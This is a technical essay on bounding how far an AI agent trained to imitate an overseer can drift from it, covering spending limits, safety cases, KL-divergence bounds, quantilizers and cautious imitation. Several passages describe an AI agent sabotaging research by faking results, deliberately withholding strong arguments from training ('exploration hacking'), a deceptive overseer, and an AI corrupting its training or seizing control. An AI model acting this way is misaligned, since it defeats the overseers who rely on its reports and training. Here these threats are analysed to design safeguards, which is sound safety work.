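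An agent that controls a physical device is closer to the continuous case, even if it writes its commands as text. If it sets a valve by writing a number with three decimal places, it has a finite number of possible actions, but Simchowitz and colleagues warn that the rounding error can itself grow exponentially.

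## What would an error budget mean for an AI overseer?

The guarantee for the chemical reactor needs a state, a model of the dynamics, limits, a way to measure drift, a margin, and a check that the student stays within its budget. Each of these has a possible counterpart when the teacher is an overseer and the student is an AI agent, but some counterparts fit much better than others.

### From reactor to agent

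*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland et al., 2025) describes language model agents using control theory. It distinguishes the text an agent writes from the action that text leads to, and defines failure by outcomes instead of words. For example, if a shopping assistant has to leave enough money in the user's account for a month's living costs, any balance below that amount is a failure, and the safety margin is the difference between the balance and that amount. The agent observes the true state only through text, such as the contents of a web page.

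| Part of the argument | Reactor | Agent and overseer |
|---|---|---|
| State | Concentration and temperature | Files, accounts, messages and what people know, most of it hidden from the agent |
| Action | Coolant flow | A payment, a command or a message |
| Dynamics | Known equations | Exact for adding a token to a text, mostly unknown for effects on the world |
| Constraints | Limits on the state and the flow | Clear for a spending limit, disputed for "harmful" advice |
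| Drift | Difference between two flows | Difference between two amounts, but often just "same" or "different" |
| Correction | Feedback shrinks a deviation by about 0.4% per step | Refunds and backups, but nothing for a disclosed secret |
| Margin | Stricter limits for later steps | A lower spending limit, but often nothing |
| Worst-case check | A proof for every state, or a test on whole runs | A test on sampled tasks, since nobody can cover every possible text |

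### A spending limit

The argument applies directly to payments. Suppose an agent may spend 1,000 a day in at most 20 payments. The overseer would choose each amount well but is too slow, so the student chooses instead, never exceeding the overseer's amount by more than 5. The total excess over 20 payments is at most 100, so if the overseer plans to spend no more than 900, the agent stays within 1,000. The error budget is 5 per payment, and the limit of 900 is a tightened constraint.

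The overseer's plan can also change after every payment, as in MPC. If the agent has spent s so far and has m payments left, the plan for the rest of the day must satisfy

planned spending ≤ 1,000 − s − 5m.

Now suppose the plan is to pay a, and the student pays a + d, with d no larger than 5. The room for the remaining payments is then

1,000 − (s + a + d) − 5(m − 1) = (1,000 − s − 5m − a) + (5 − d).

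The first bracket is at least as large as the rest of the old plan, and the second can't be negative, so the rest of the old plan still fits, which is recursive feasibility again. Any part of the reserve that the student doesn't use becomes available for later payments. After ten payments of exactly 45, the overseer can plan to spend 500 on the other ten instead of 450.

Unlike a deviation in the reactor, an overpayment doesn't fade. The reserve therefore grows in proportion to the number of payments, and with 200 payments a day it would use up the whole 1,000. The cap on the number of payments matters as much as the error budget, so the bank, rather than the student, should enforce it.

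The bank could also enforce the limit by declining any payment that would take total spending above 1,000. This is a kind of projection, and it works no matter how inaccurate the student is. But if the last payment of the day is the rent, declining it may do more harm than overspending. An overseer that plans with a margin leaves room for the rent from the start.

Pandya and colleagues tested a similar problem. Their agent had a shopping cart worth more than its $50 budget and could remove at most five items before checkout. An agent that removes cheap items first may be unable to get the total below $50 with the removals it has left. After they trained a small language model on the outcomes, it succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, up from five.

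However, a limit on amounts doesn't catch other errors, such as paying the wrong person. A student that pays a fraudster the exact amount the overseer would have paid someone else has zero drift by this measure.

### Actions with no small version

Deleting a file is all or nothing, so if the overseer would keep the file and the student deletes it, there is no natural measure of how far apart the two actions are. We could set the drift to 0 when the actions match and 1 when they don't, but then any budget below 1 allows no disagreement and a budget of 1 allows everything. The overseer also can't leave a margin for drift by choosing a slightly milder version of an action such as disclosing a password.

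Counting changed words doesn't help either. Removing "not" from "Do not delete the backup" reverses the instruction, while two emails that share no sentences may have the same effect. Comparing outcomes makes more sense, as Nubert and colleagues did when they measured how far an error moved their robot arm. But they had a model that predicted the arm's movement, whereas for an email, someone would have to predict what the recipient will do.

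The proofs that cover the state space with training points also fail for an overseer, because they assume that the teacher's action changes little between neighbouring states. A stray space in a delete command can make it erase a whole disk instead of one folder, so an overseer should approve one version and refuse the other. A student that judges one version correctly may still misjudge the other.

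Engineers can sometimes make such mistakes less harmful. Deleted files can stay in a recycle bin for a week, and emails can wait in an outbox for ten minutes. If someone notices a mistake in time, they only have to undo it. Where this isn't possible, engineers can only try to make mistakes rare. Drift is then a difference between the student's probabilities and the teacher's, and the harm that a small difference can allow depends on the worst thing the student might do.

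### If no single mistake is a disaster

Limiting how often mistakes happen is enough if each one does little harm. *Low stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so only average behaviour over a long time matters. The AI keeps training while it is in use. It may do badly for a while in a new kind of situation, but training on that situation corrects it before the harm adds up.

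Let h be the most that one bad decision can cost if the AI behaves well from then on. Let k be the delay before retraining takes effect, counted in decisions. Over T decisions, the goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an AI that always behaves well, to at most a constant times

h k √T.

The total grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero.

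The reasoning is similar to the proof for DAgger, and h plays the role that u played there, as the most a single wrong action could add to the total loss if the teacher took over immediately afterwards. Handing over one decision at a time splits the total loss into losses from individual decisions, and online learning theory can bound their sum.

The bound depends heavily on the delay k. Even without any training, the total loss could not exceed hT. Ignoring the constant, the bound improves on this only when T is larger than k². With a delay of 1,000 decisions, T must be more than a million. After 100 million decisions, the average loss per decision is at most a tenth of h.

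In the reactor, the error budget limits the size of each disturbance, and robust planning keeps every run within the limits. In a low-stakes setting, h limits the harm from each decision, and training makes bad decisions rarer. The low-stakes guarantee is weaker because it limits only the total harm over a long period, so an agent could still make many harmful decisions in a single week.

It also depends on the overseer scoring decisions correctly. The mathematical bound holds for convex problems, but training a neural network is not a convex problem. Christiano expects something similar to hold in practice but does not prove it. The AI must also be unable to corrupt its own training or seize control before the next correction. Even if each decision has low stakes, the situation could still deteriorate in "a thousand tiny pieces" if people can't understand what the individual decisions do.

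### A safety case based on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea. A *safety case* is an argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe to use for a given purpose. The paper's case is about an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results.

The trusted procedure here is an enormous hypothetical debate that follows every possible argument and counterargument and asks a simulated human judge about each line of reasoning. Since this debate is too large to run, two AI systems instead debate along a single line, and training rewards them according to the judge's decision. Buhl and colleagues compare this to Go, where one game between strong players is evidence of who would win if they could explore every possible move.

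The agent is therefore the student of a teacher that nobody can run. For the reactor, engineers could compute the teacher's action in any state and measure the drift. With the agent, they would need a proof that the debate rules lead to the same answers as the full debate would.

Even then, training would reproduce those answers only approximately. The safety case therefore assumes that small changes in the probabilities fed into the full debate would not change its result. This assumption is the closest counterpart to a teacher that tolerates its student's mistakes, but Buhl and colleagues do not yet know how to support it. In the debate format they have in mind, questions for which the assumption fails get no answer, so the agent would become less useful but not less safe.

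The safety case has four main claims:

1. Training has found nearly the best strategies for the debate game.
2. An agent that plays these strategies is wrong in at most a small share ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training keeps its error rate in use below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. An agent with that error rate cannot do unacceptable harm.

The first claim could fail through *exploration hacking*. A debater might deliberately avoid trying a strong counterargument to keep it hidden from people, so training can't reward it. Buhl and colleagues need a guarantee that this isn't happening but don't know how to get one. One idea is to hold one debater fixed and train its opponent further. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, the opponent probably wasn't missing a much better strategy.

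For the second claim, random mistakes by the judges should average out during training, but systematic ones will not. A debater might also win with an argument whose flaw neither side can find. Continued training against the same judges would not remove such errors, so the bound on the total loss gains a second term:

h k √T + h ε′ T.

This term grows in proportion to the number of decisions. To maintain the third claim, every answer and action has to go through a debate, and the agent has to be retrained after every k steps for as long as it runs.

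The fourth claim depends on the setting. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a research paper. Its operators then reset the data centre. A checker model debates the paper several times, and the company uses it only if it passes every time. The hope is that sabotage would require many bad actions in one run.

Suppose an attack takes ten bad actions, and the agent performs 1,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1%, or one bad action per run on average. If errors were independent, ten or more would occur in about one run in nine million. But an agent could commit ten errors in every tenth run and none in the others, with the same average. Buhl and colleagues assume that the agent uses its errors as harmfully as it can, so the limit has to hold within each run. The resets are meant to stop it from spreading an attack over several runs.

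They conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques". In a high-stakes setting, the last two claims fail, because one bad action may be enough and retraining would come too late.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for justifying a system after it has been developed. In established safety engineering, a safety case helps people find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. Control engineers who use error budgets are closer to that practice, because they choose the budget before they train the student and redesign the teacher if its margin is too small.

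### Are guarantees possible for general AI?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems with dangerous abilities should come with quantitative guarantees. The approach has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the AI's behaviour against both.

A neural network could help build the world model by approximating *Bayesian inference*, which weighs every possible theory of how the world works by how well it fits the data. Doing this exactly would take far too much computation. Dalrymple and colleagues expect more training to bring the approximation closer to the exact answer, and they suggest estimating the remaining error by sampling.

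They also show that errors in the world model weaken a safety proof as the number of steps grows. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is one in 10,000, this bound is 99% for 100 steps but only 37% for 10,000.

Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough model. Dickson argues in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that the proofs would apply only to a simplified picture of the world. Hatfield-Dodds adds in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a language model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. In this view, adding a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality.

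Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model can be imprecise and still support a proof. If the model predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and this is true, the exact temperature doesn't matter. The robot arm's error budget worked this way because its designers needed only an upper limit on the model's error. It would also be enough to check that each action leaves the system in a state from which a simpler backup controller can recover, without verifying the large AI itself. Hose and colleagues did something similar with their stored plans.

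But Ammann concedes that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain to define safety formally. Ammann considers power grids and supply chains more promising. Hatfield-Dodds, in a comment on this reply, objects that advocates point to well-understood, closed domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, and to general AI when they argue that guarantees are needed.

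The two sides disagree more about how far verification will extend than about what is possible today. Better AI provers make the verifier's work easier, but Dickson thinks many of the hardest problems lie in the model and the specification. Ammann expects AI to help there too, for example by finding cases where a draft specification permits something its human authors didn't intend.

The largest test of the idea, the Safeguarded AI programme at the British research agency ARIA, has since changed direction. It originally aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the revised plan, describes a timely international consensus as less likely and begins with cybersecurity. It also moves £18 million from training specialised AI models to developing verification tools. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded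 AI pivot* (2025), general models had improved so quickly that training specialised ones seemed much less valuable.

The new plan still includes proofs about neural controllers. An AI would search for a *certificate*, such as a function whose value falls at every step, which shows that the system settles. A small trusted program would then check it. In model predictive control (MPC), the total cost of the controller's best plan serves as this function. Similar methods could cover an agent's spending limits or access to files, but no comparable certificate exists to show that its advice is harmless.

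### If the overseer is wrong

A drift limit ties the student to the overseer's mistakes as well as its good judgement. Suppose an overseer gives the wrong verdict in 5% of cases, and the student disagrees with it in at most 1%. This guarantees that the student is wrong in at most 6% of cases, but it also means the student is wrong in at least 4%, even if it could have learned to do better.

Pandya and colleagues' driving experiment shows how much the choice of teacher matters. A controller that knew the exact positions of the car and the obstacles failed in 13.2% of runs. A language model that saw only written descriptions and learned from this controller's labels failed in 16.2%. When they used another language model as the judge instead, the student failed in 55.6%.

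A student that learned from the results of its driving, without a judge, failed in 18.8% of cases. So learning from outcomes can be much better than copying a poor overseer's verdicts. But it requires a simulator that reliably shows what goes wrong, which many tasks for AI agents still lack.

A more serious worry is that an AI overseer might be deliberately deceptive. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* considers how to copy a misaligned model's abilities without its bad intentions. Developers could choose tasks on which the model behaves well, remove suspicious examples, and train a weaker model on the rest. But some bad examples may be too subtle to notice, and the student might end up with a similar internal structure even if every example is harmless. In this case, developers want the student to drift from its teacher in exactly the situations where the teacher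 would misbehave, and a tight limit on drift everywhere would prevent that.

Limiting drift only in the dangerous direction is one way to leave room for improvement. In the spending example, the student can pay at most 5 more than the overseer would, but it can pay any amount less. For verdicts, the limit could apply only to actions that the student approves and the overseer would have refused.

Of the 1,053 dangerous commands in Anthropic's test of human reviewers, the automated check let through only six that the person had caught. Its drift in the dangerous direction was about 0.6%, compared with 77% overall, so it would have met a one-sided budget of 1% but not a two-sided one.

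A student that refuses everything would satisfy a one-sided budget, so developers need a separate limit on unnecessary refusals. Refusing can also be unsafe. As Pandya and colleagues point out, an AI that declines to steer a car heading for an obstacle can cause a crash.

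## How much harm can a small divergence allow?

For an all-or-nothing action, like deleting a database, drift is the difference between the student's and the teacher's probability of taking it. Suppose the teacher would delete the database in one run out of a million, and the student's probabilities are very close to the teacher's. How often could the student delete it?

Let p be the probability that one of the teacher's runs contains some bad event, and q the same probability for the student. A run is everything the agent writes during a task, plus the replies it gets from files, servers and people. Given the same history, each possible reply is equally likely under either policy, so only the agent's tokens can make a run more likely under one policy than the other.

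### What each distance allows

If the total variation distance between the two distributions over runs is at most δ, then by definition

q ≤ p + δ.

With δ = 0.0001 and p = one in a million, q can be as high as 101 in a million. The teacher's safety hardly affects this limit. If the teacher never deleted a database, the limit for the student would still be 100 in a million.

Suppose instead that no run is more than c times as likely under the student as under the teacher. Adding up the probabilities of all the runs that contain the bad event gives

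q ≤ cp.

With c = 2 the risk at most doubles, and the student never does anything that the teacher never does.

The KL divergence takes more work. Sort the runs into those with the bad event and those without, and keep only the total probability of each group. Merging outcomes can't increase a KL divergence, because it only removes information that could tell the two policies apart. So if KL(student‖teacher) for whole runs is at most K,

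q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ K.

The left side is zero when q = p and rises as q increases above p, so the inequality holds up to some largest q. This value has no simple formula, but you can find it with a few guesses on a calculator. For p = one in a million and K = 0.01 nats, it is q = 0.00157, which makes the two terms about 0.0116 and −0.0016. A student only 0.01 nats from its teacher could therefore delete the database in 0.16% of runs, about 1,600 times as often as the teacher. With K = 10 nats, q can reach 76%.

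The limit is loose because KL depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the student's and teacher's probabilities. Making a one-in-a-million event certain takes a divergence of only ln(1,000,000) = 13.8 nats. If the teacher's probability p of the harmful event falls from one in a million to one in a billion, a divergence of 0.01 nats still allows the student a 0.08% chance of it, so making the teacher a thousand times safer only halves the limit.

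No proof can tighten this inequality without further assumptions, because a student reaches the limit exactly if it imitates the teacher's bad runs 0.16% of the time and the teacher's good runs otherwise. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, interpret KL as the average amount of evidence that a policy's actions give about which policy produced them. At 0.01 nats, a single run of this student gives, on average, almost no evidence that it came from the student rather than the teacher.

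### Budgets for 10,000 tokens

Developers usually report KL per token, but the inequality uses the total for a run. This total is the sum of the KL at every token, averaged over the student's own runs. Even 0.001 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 10,000 tokens. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to consider total KL for this kind of work.

*Pinsker's inequality* converts KL into total variation:

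total variation ≤ √(KL / 2).

To keep total variation below 0.0001 for the whole run, KL has to be at most 2 × 0.0001² = 2 × 10⁻⁸ nats, or 2 × 10⁻¹² per token.

Pinsker's inequality is very loose for a single rare event. Putting its limit of q = 101 in a million straight into the KL inequality gives K = 0.00037, or 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ nats per token, which is about 18,000 times the divergence that Pinsker's inequality allows for the same limit. Pinsker's inequality is still useful when p is unknown, and it holds for both directions of KL.

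The ratios between the student's and teacher's probabilities multiply from token to token. If the student never gives a token more than 1.00007 times the teacher's probability, then no run of 10,000 tokens is more than 1.00007^10,000 ≈ 2 times as likely under the student as under the teacher. With the same per-token limit, a token that the teacher writes half the time has a probability of at most 50.0035% under the student.

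### Which direction of KL?

KL(student‖teacher) averages over what the student does, and KL(teacher‖student) over what the teacher does. Limiting KL(teacher‖student) gives the same inequality with p and q swapped:

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ K.

When p is tiny, the first term hardly counts, and q can be as high as about 1 − e^(−K). For p = one in a million, the two directions compare as follows:

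| KL for the whole run (nats) | Highest q if this is KL(student‖teacher) | Highest q if this is KL(teacher‖student) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.023% | 0.10% |
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10 | 76% | over 99.99% |

The two directions of KL divergence differ most for actions that the teacher never performs, such as landing tails when the teacher is a two-headed coin. Any finite limit on KL(student‖teacher) rules these actions out, but a limit of 0.01 nats on KL(teacher‖student) allows them up to about 1% of the time.

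Behaviour cloning with log-loss minimises KL(teacher‖student), which is the more permissive of the two. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves that with n recorded runs, this divergence falls roughly in proportion to 1/n. But the student in the proof gives every action some probability, because a zero for something the teacher does would make the divergence infinite. When the number of states is finite, the student's probability for an action is

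(times the teacher took it + 1) / (visits to the state + number of possible actions).

After 1,000 visits to a state with ten possible actions, the student assigns a probability of about 0.1% to each action the teacher never took. This student is excellent by the theorem's measure, but its KL(student‖teacher) may be infinite.

On-policy distillation normally minimises KL(student‖teacher), summed over the tokens of the student's own runs. As *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains, this penalises the student for producing text to which the teacher assigns low probability, but not for leaving out text the teacher often produces. The direction of the KL can be chosen separately from which model generates the training runs. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) tested both directions on both kinds of runs. KL(student‖teacher) made the student's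 output less varied and KL(teacher‖student) made it more varied, and the choice of direction mattered two to three times as much as the choice of runs.

A language model teacher gives almost every token some probability, so "never" means "with a very small p". Training may also miss rare tokens. The most common method scores only the token the student wrote, according to *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (Yang, Tang et al., 2026). This gives the right KL on average, but if the student writes a dangerous command once in a million runs, typical training will never sample it. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) uses a different shortcut, comparing only the student's 16 most likely tokens at each position. A dangerous token ranked 17th then goes unpenalised, however unlikely it is under the teacher.

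Training can also stall while the student is still far from the teacher. Suppose the student gives one token a probability of 99.9%, and the teacher gives it 0.1%. The total variation distance is 0.998, and KL(student‖teacher) is 6.9 nats. The *gradient* determines how much a training step changes the token's score. By the formulas in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), the gradient is 0.998 for KL(teacher‖student) but only 0.014 for KL(student‖teacher). *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) proves that the gradient can approach zero while the total variation distance approaches 1. Developers therefore have to check the KL itself, because a student that has stopped changing may still be very different from its teacher.

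### How far apart are real students and teachers?

Real students diverge from their teachers by far more than these budgets allow. In *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to copy a version of itself that had extra training in mathematics. On new problems, the student diverged from its teacher by about 0.048 nats per token, which would add up to about 480 nats over 10,000 tokens.

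Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Do As I Do, Not As I Say*, trained a 2-billion-parameter model to imitate an 8-billion-parameter teacher in answering questions about charts. The average KL fell from 0.41 to 0.15 nats per token during training. Answers are about 130 tokens long, so the final KL is about 19 nats per answer. Since 13.8 nats are enough to make a one-in-a-million event certain, KL puts no limit on q for either student.

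Could better training meet the budgets? Part of the difficulty is that computers round numbers. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, ran the same model in two ways that should give identical results, once processing the whole text together and once reusing stored results from earlier tokens. Here are their measurements alongside the budgets and the two students:

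| | KL per token (nats) | Total for 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Budget for total variation of 0.0001, by Pinsker | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Same model run in two ways, 32-bit numbers | 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Budget for a risk of 101 in a million, directly from KL | 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.00037 |
| Same model run in two ways, 16-bit numbers (FP16) | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.18 |
| Same model run in two ways, 16-bit numbers (BF16) | 0.0011 | 11 |
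| Student and teacher, mathematics | 0.048 | 480 |
| Student and teacher, charts | 0.15 | 1,500 |

Even with 32-bit numbers, rounding alone could make a perfect copy exceed the Pinsker budget by a factor of 40. 32-bit arithmetic is precise enough to meet the direct budget, but the 16-bit formats that developers often use to save memory and time are not.

Such small divergences are also hard to measure. For the 32-bit comparison in the table, the usual function in PyTorch, a machine learning library, returned a negative number about 22 times the size of the true value, even though a KL divergence can't be negative. The function subtracts nearly equal numbers, and the rounding errors are much larger than the difference. Yang and colleagues avoid this with a rearranged formula that uses the model's raw scores and was accurate to within 0.05%.

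The number format can change the student as well as the measurement. *How Much Do Teacher Bridges Matter in Interleaved On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) compared students with their own starting point after only four training updates. They had moved by less than 0.005 nats per token in BF16, but by about 0.1 in 32-bit arithmetic, where they could no longer finish their answers. Most of the changes to their weights were small enough for BF16 to round away. A limit measured in one format may not hold if the student later runs in another.

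### Quantilizers

A limit on the ratio is much stronger than one on KL, and a proposal for safer AI called a *quantilizer* has such a limit built in. A quantilizer starts from a trusted base distribution, such as the actions a person might take. It ranks the actions by how useful they seem and picks one at random from the top share s of the distribution. Jessica Taylor proposed this in a 2016 paper as an alternative to always taking the highest-scoring action, since its score may come from a flaw in the scoring.

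With s = 0.1, all the probability goes to the best tenth of the distribution, so no action becomes more than ten times as likely. In general,

quantilizer(a) ≤ base(a) / s,

and therefore

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/s) × expected cost of the base distribution.

*New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the factors as 10 for the top 10% and 100 for the top 1%. The guarantee covers any non-negative cost, including costs nobody thought to write down.

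A quantilizer with s = 0.1 is ln 10 = 2.3 nats from its base distribution. If the base distribution produces a disaster once in a million times, the quantilizer produces it at most once in 100,000. A student constrained only to stay within 2.3 nats of the same base distribution could produce it 20% of the time.

Taylor also proved that no policy with the same guarantee can achieve a higher score. If a policy made some action more than 1/s times as likely, all the hidden harm might be in that action. *when to use quantilization*, a post about these results, points out that subtracting a penalty for unlikely actions from the score is not a substitute, because an agent that maximises the combined score tends to choose one fixed action, whose hidden harm could be unlimited.

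The restriction to costs that are never negative matters, though, because ordinary actions might sometimes do enormous harm and sometimes enormous good, which roughly cancel out. A quantilizer could then do up to ten times the harm without the good. In that case, according to the post, only imitating the base distribution exactly still gives a guarantee.

The risk also multiplies when the agent selects repeatedly. An agent that picks from the top tenth of its options at each of six steps can make a bad sequence a million times as likely. To keep the risk from more than doubling over 10,000 tokens, it could discard only the worst 0.007% of options at each token. Ranking whole runs is better. For example, if the teacher writes ten complete runs and the agent carries out the one that scores best, the chance of a bad run is at most ten times the teacher's, but this makes an already slow teacher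 ten times slower.

### Constrained policy optimisation

Quantilizers limit how much likelier any action can become, while *constrained policy optimisation* limits the expected total cost. The method comes from reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from rewards by trial and error. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) improve a policy in small steps. Each new policy must stay within an average KL of δ from the old one, which corresponds to the teacher.

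Suppose that an estimate based on the old policy's runs puts the new policy's total cost at no more than the limit d. The true cost J then satisfies

J ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)².

Here γ is a discount factor, slightly below 1, that makes each later step count less. Much like u in the DAgger bound, ε is the most that the expected cost can change, in any state, if the new policy chooses one action and the old policy chooses all later ones.

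The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is in effect the length of a run, and it is squared for much the same reason that Ross and Bagnell's bound contains T².

With γ = 0.99, the effective length is 100 steps, so if each step costs between 0 and 1, the total can't be more than 100. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the formula allows the total to exceed the limit by 1,400, so it guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing an excess of at most 1 would require a δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁹. Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that steps small enough for a strict guarantee are too small in practice. They take larger steps, and in their simulations of walking robots the policies still largely respected the constraints.

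A bound that grows with the square of the text's length in tokens, T, is even weaker for long texts. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives bounds for language models that grow with T^1.5 or T instead of T². At 10,000 tokens, ignoring constants, these are 100 and 10,000 times lower. However, they depend on the largest divergence at any token, so a developer who knows only the average divergence can't use them.

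### Why the worst case is rarely the likely one

The KL inequality allows the 11 nats of BF16 rounding error in the table to turn a one-in-a-million event into one that happens 83% of the time. Nobody expects rounding to do that, because it has no tendency to make disasters more likely. The inequality can't rule this out because K alone doesn't show where the differences are.

Suppose a student is 0.01 nats from its teacher and the difference is spread evenly over all kinds of runs. Each run then typically becomes about 14% more or less likely. If this also holds for the bad runs, the student's risk is close to one in a million, well below the worst case of 1,570 in a million.

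Yu and colleagues found a similar tolerance in their distillation experiments. The software that writes the student's practice answers differs slightly from the model in training, normally by 0.0008 nats per token. Training still worked well when this gap was over 200 times as large, and failed when it was about twice that size. But they measured the student's general quality, which could stay the same while a very rare behaviour became much more common.

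A student trained by imitation has no particular reason to use all its allowed KL divergence on one bad action, but a student rewarded for results might. Cohen and colleagues prove that if a student maximises a reward under a total variation limit, only the actions with the highest reward become more likely. If the reward is flawed, those actions may be harmful.

Knowing where the drift occurs would allow much tighter limits. Suppose an agent has at most ten opportunities per run to delete a database. At each of them, in every state the student reaches, the teacher's chance of doing so is at most one in ten million, and the student's is at most twice that. The student's total risk is then at most

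10 × 2 × 10⁻⁷ = two in a million,

however much it differs from the teacher in the rest of the text. The teacher has to be safe in all those states, including ones it would never have reached itself.

Developers can already measure drift separately for different kinds of token, as Yang, Yan and colleagues did during the chart training. The line with the final answer accounted for 1.3 times its proportional share of the total KL in the first ten steps, but only 0.27 times by the end. So most of the remaining drift was in the working.

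Direct testing can also be more informative than KL. If nobody sees the bad event in about 2,900 runs of the student, the event's probability is below 0.16% with 99% confidence. A KL of 0.01 nats per run would give the same limit, but no real student in the table comes close to a KL that low. The test only works if testers can recognise the event and the tasks resemble those in real use.

All of these bounds also assume we know the teacher's risk p. Confirming by testing alone that p is below one in a million would take millions of runs of the slow teacher.

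## What happens in situations the teacher never showed?

A limit on drift is useful only if someone can work out what the teacher would have done. In a situation unlike any in the training data, the student has to extrapolate, and several answers may fit the data equally well. Thousands of examples might teach an email assistant when its owner replies to a message and when they forward it, but give no evidence of what they would do with a court summons.

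Imitation theory usually lets the student make mistakes and start again. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, note that earlier guarantees all assume an environment that restarts, as if every crashed car came with a free replacement. But a client who leaves after a bad experience may never come back. Their student learns while it works, and when it is unsure, it asks the teacher before anything happens. (DAgger asks too, but only after the student has acted.)

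### Acting only where the plausible teachers agree

The student starts with a list of models of the teacher. Each model is a complete rule that gives a probability for every action in every situation, and each has a prior weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. At every step, the student does the following:

1. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so models that gave high probabilities to the teacher's past choices gain weight. The student's own actions don't count as evidence.
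2. It keeps the plausible models. A model stays if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the heavier models, where α is a very small number.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining models assigns to it.
4. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, θ, it asks the teacher to choose the action.

Suppose two models of the email assistant's owner remain:

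| | Reply | Forward | Delete | Ask the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 30% | 0% | – |
| Model B | 60% | 30% | 10% | – |
| Student | 60% | 30% | 0% | 10% |

An ordinary Bayesian student would average the two models and, if they had equal weights, delete the email 5% of the time. The cautious student never deletes it without asking, because model A never would. If model A is the right one, the owner's answers add 7% to the replies and 3% to the forwards, for totals of 67% and 33%. No action is more than 1.1 times as likely as it would be with the owner in control. In general, as long as the true model is on the list,

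student(a) ≤ (1 + θ) × teacher(a).

The models mostly agree about a familiar kind of email because there has been plenty of evidence about it, so θ is close to zero. They may disagree completely about a court summons, in which case the student always asks.

### How often does the student have to ask?

All this depends on the true model staying on the list. If its prior weight is w, the chance that it ever drops out is at most α/w. This is because 1 divided by the true model's current weight starts at 1/w, and its expected value never rises as long as the answers come from the true teacher. The chance that a positive quantity like this ever reaches 1/α is at most α/w, and the true model can't drop out before that happens.

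Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove a limit on the questions. If there are |A| possible actions, then

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ s, where s = |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

The cube appears because the student learns only when it asks the teacher. Each answer is evidence against the models that predicted it badly, so the total squared disagreement over the steps where the teacher answers has a finite expected value. At each step, the squared disagreement is θ² and the teacher answers with probability θ, so the step adds θ³ to that expected value.

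The student never has to stop asking questions, but it must ask them less often over time. For example, the sum of the cubes is finite if θ falls in proportion to t^(−0.4), where t is the number of steps so far. If θ starts at 1, the student then asks about 6,600 questions in its first million steps.

### A travel agent with fussy clients

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tried the method in a small simulation. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients and makes four yes-or-no choices for each recommendation, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the agent says yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. That makes 3¹² = 531,441 possible models of the agent, and the student gives each the same prior weight. Clients leave if their recommendations seem to come from the wrong probabilities. For example, a client who always wants a Michelin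 star leaves after one restaurant without one.

With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the student asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 simulations. Clients want a recommendation in three steps out of eight, so the student asked for help with about 4% of recommendations. No client left in any simulation, but 20 runs rule out only failure rates above about 21% at 99% confidence. The simulations do show that the student can quickly take over most of the recommendations.

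The student is very cautious. After 1,000 steps in one simulation, the most likely model gave a 22% chance to one set of features for the second client, while another model gave it 11%. The evidence had made the other model about four million times less likely, but that model was still above the cut-off, so the student used its 11%.

### Putting the numbers into the last theorem

The paper's main safety result concerns events that the teacher makes unlikely. Let p be the probability of a bad event in the first t steps if the teacher chooses every action, and q the probability that it happens with the student in charge while the true model stays on the list. The proof leads to

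q × exp(−(t²s/q)^(1/3)) ≤ p.

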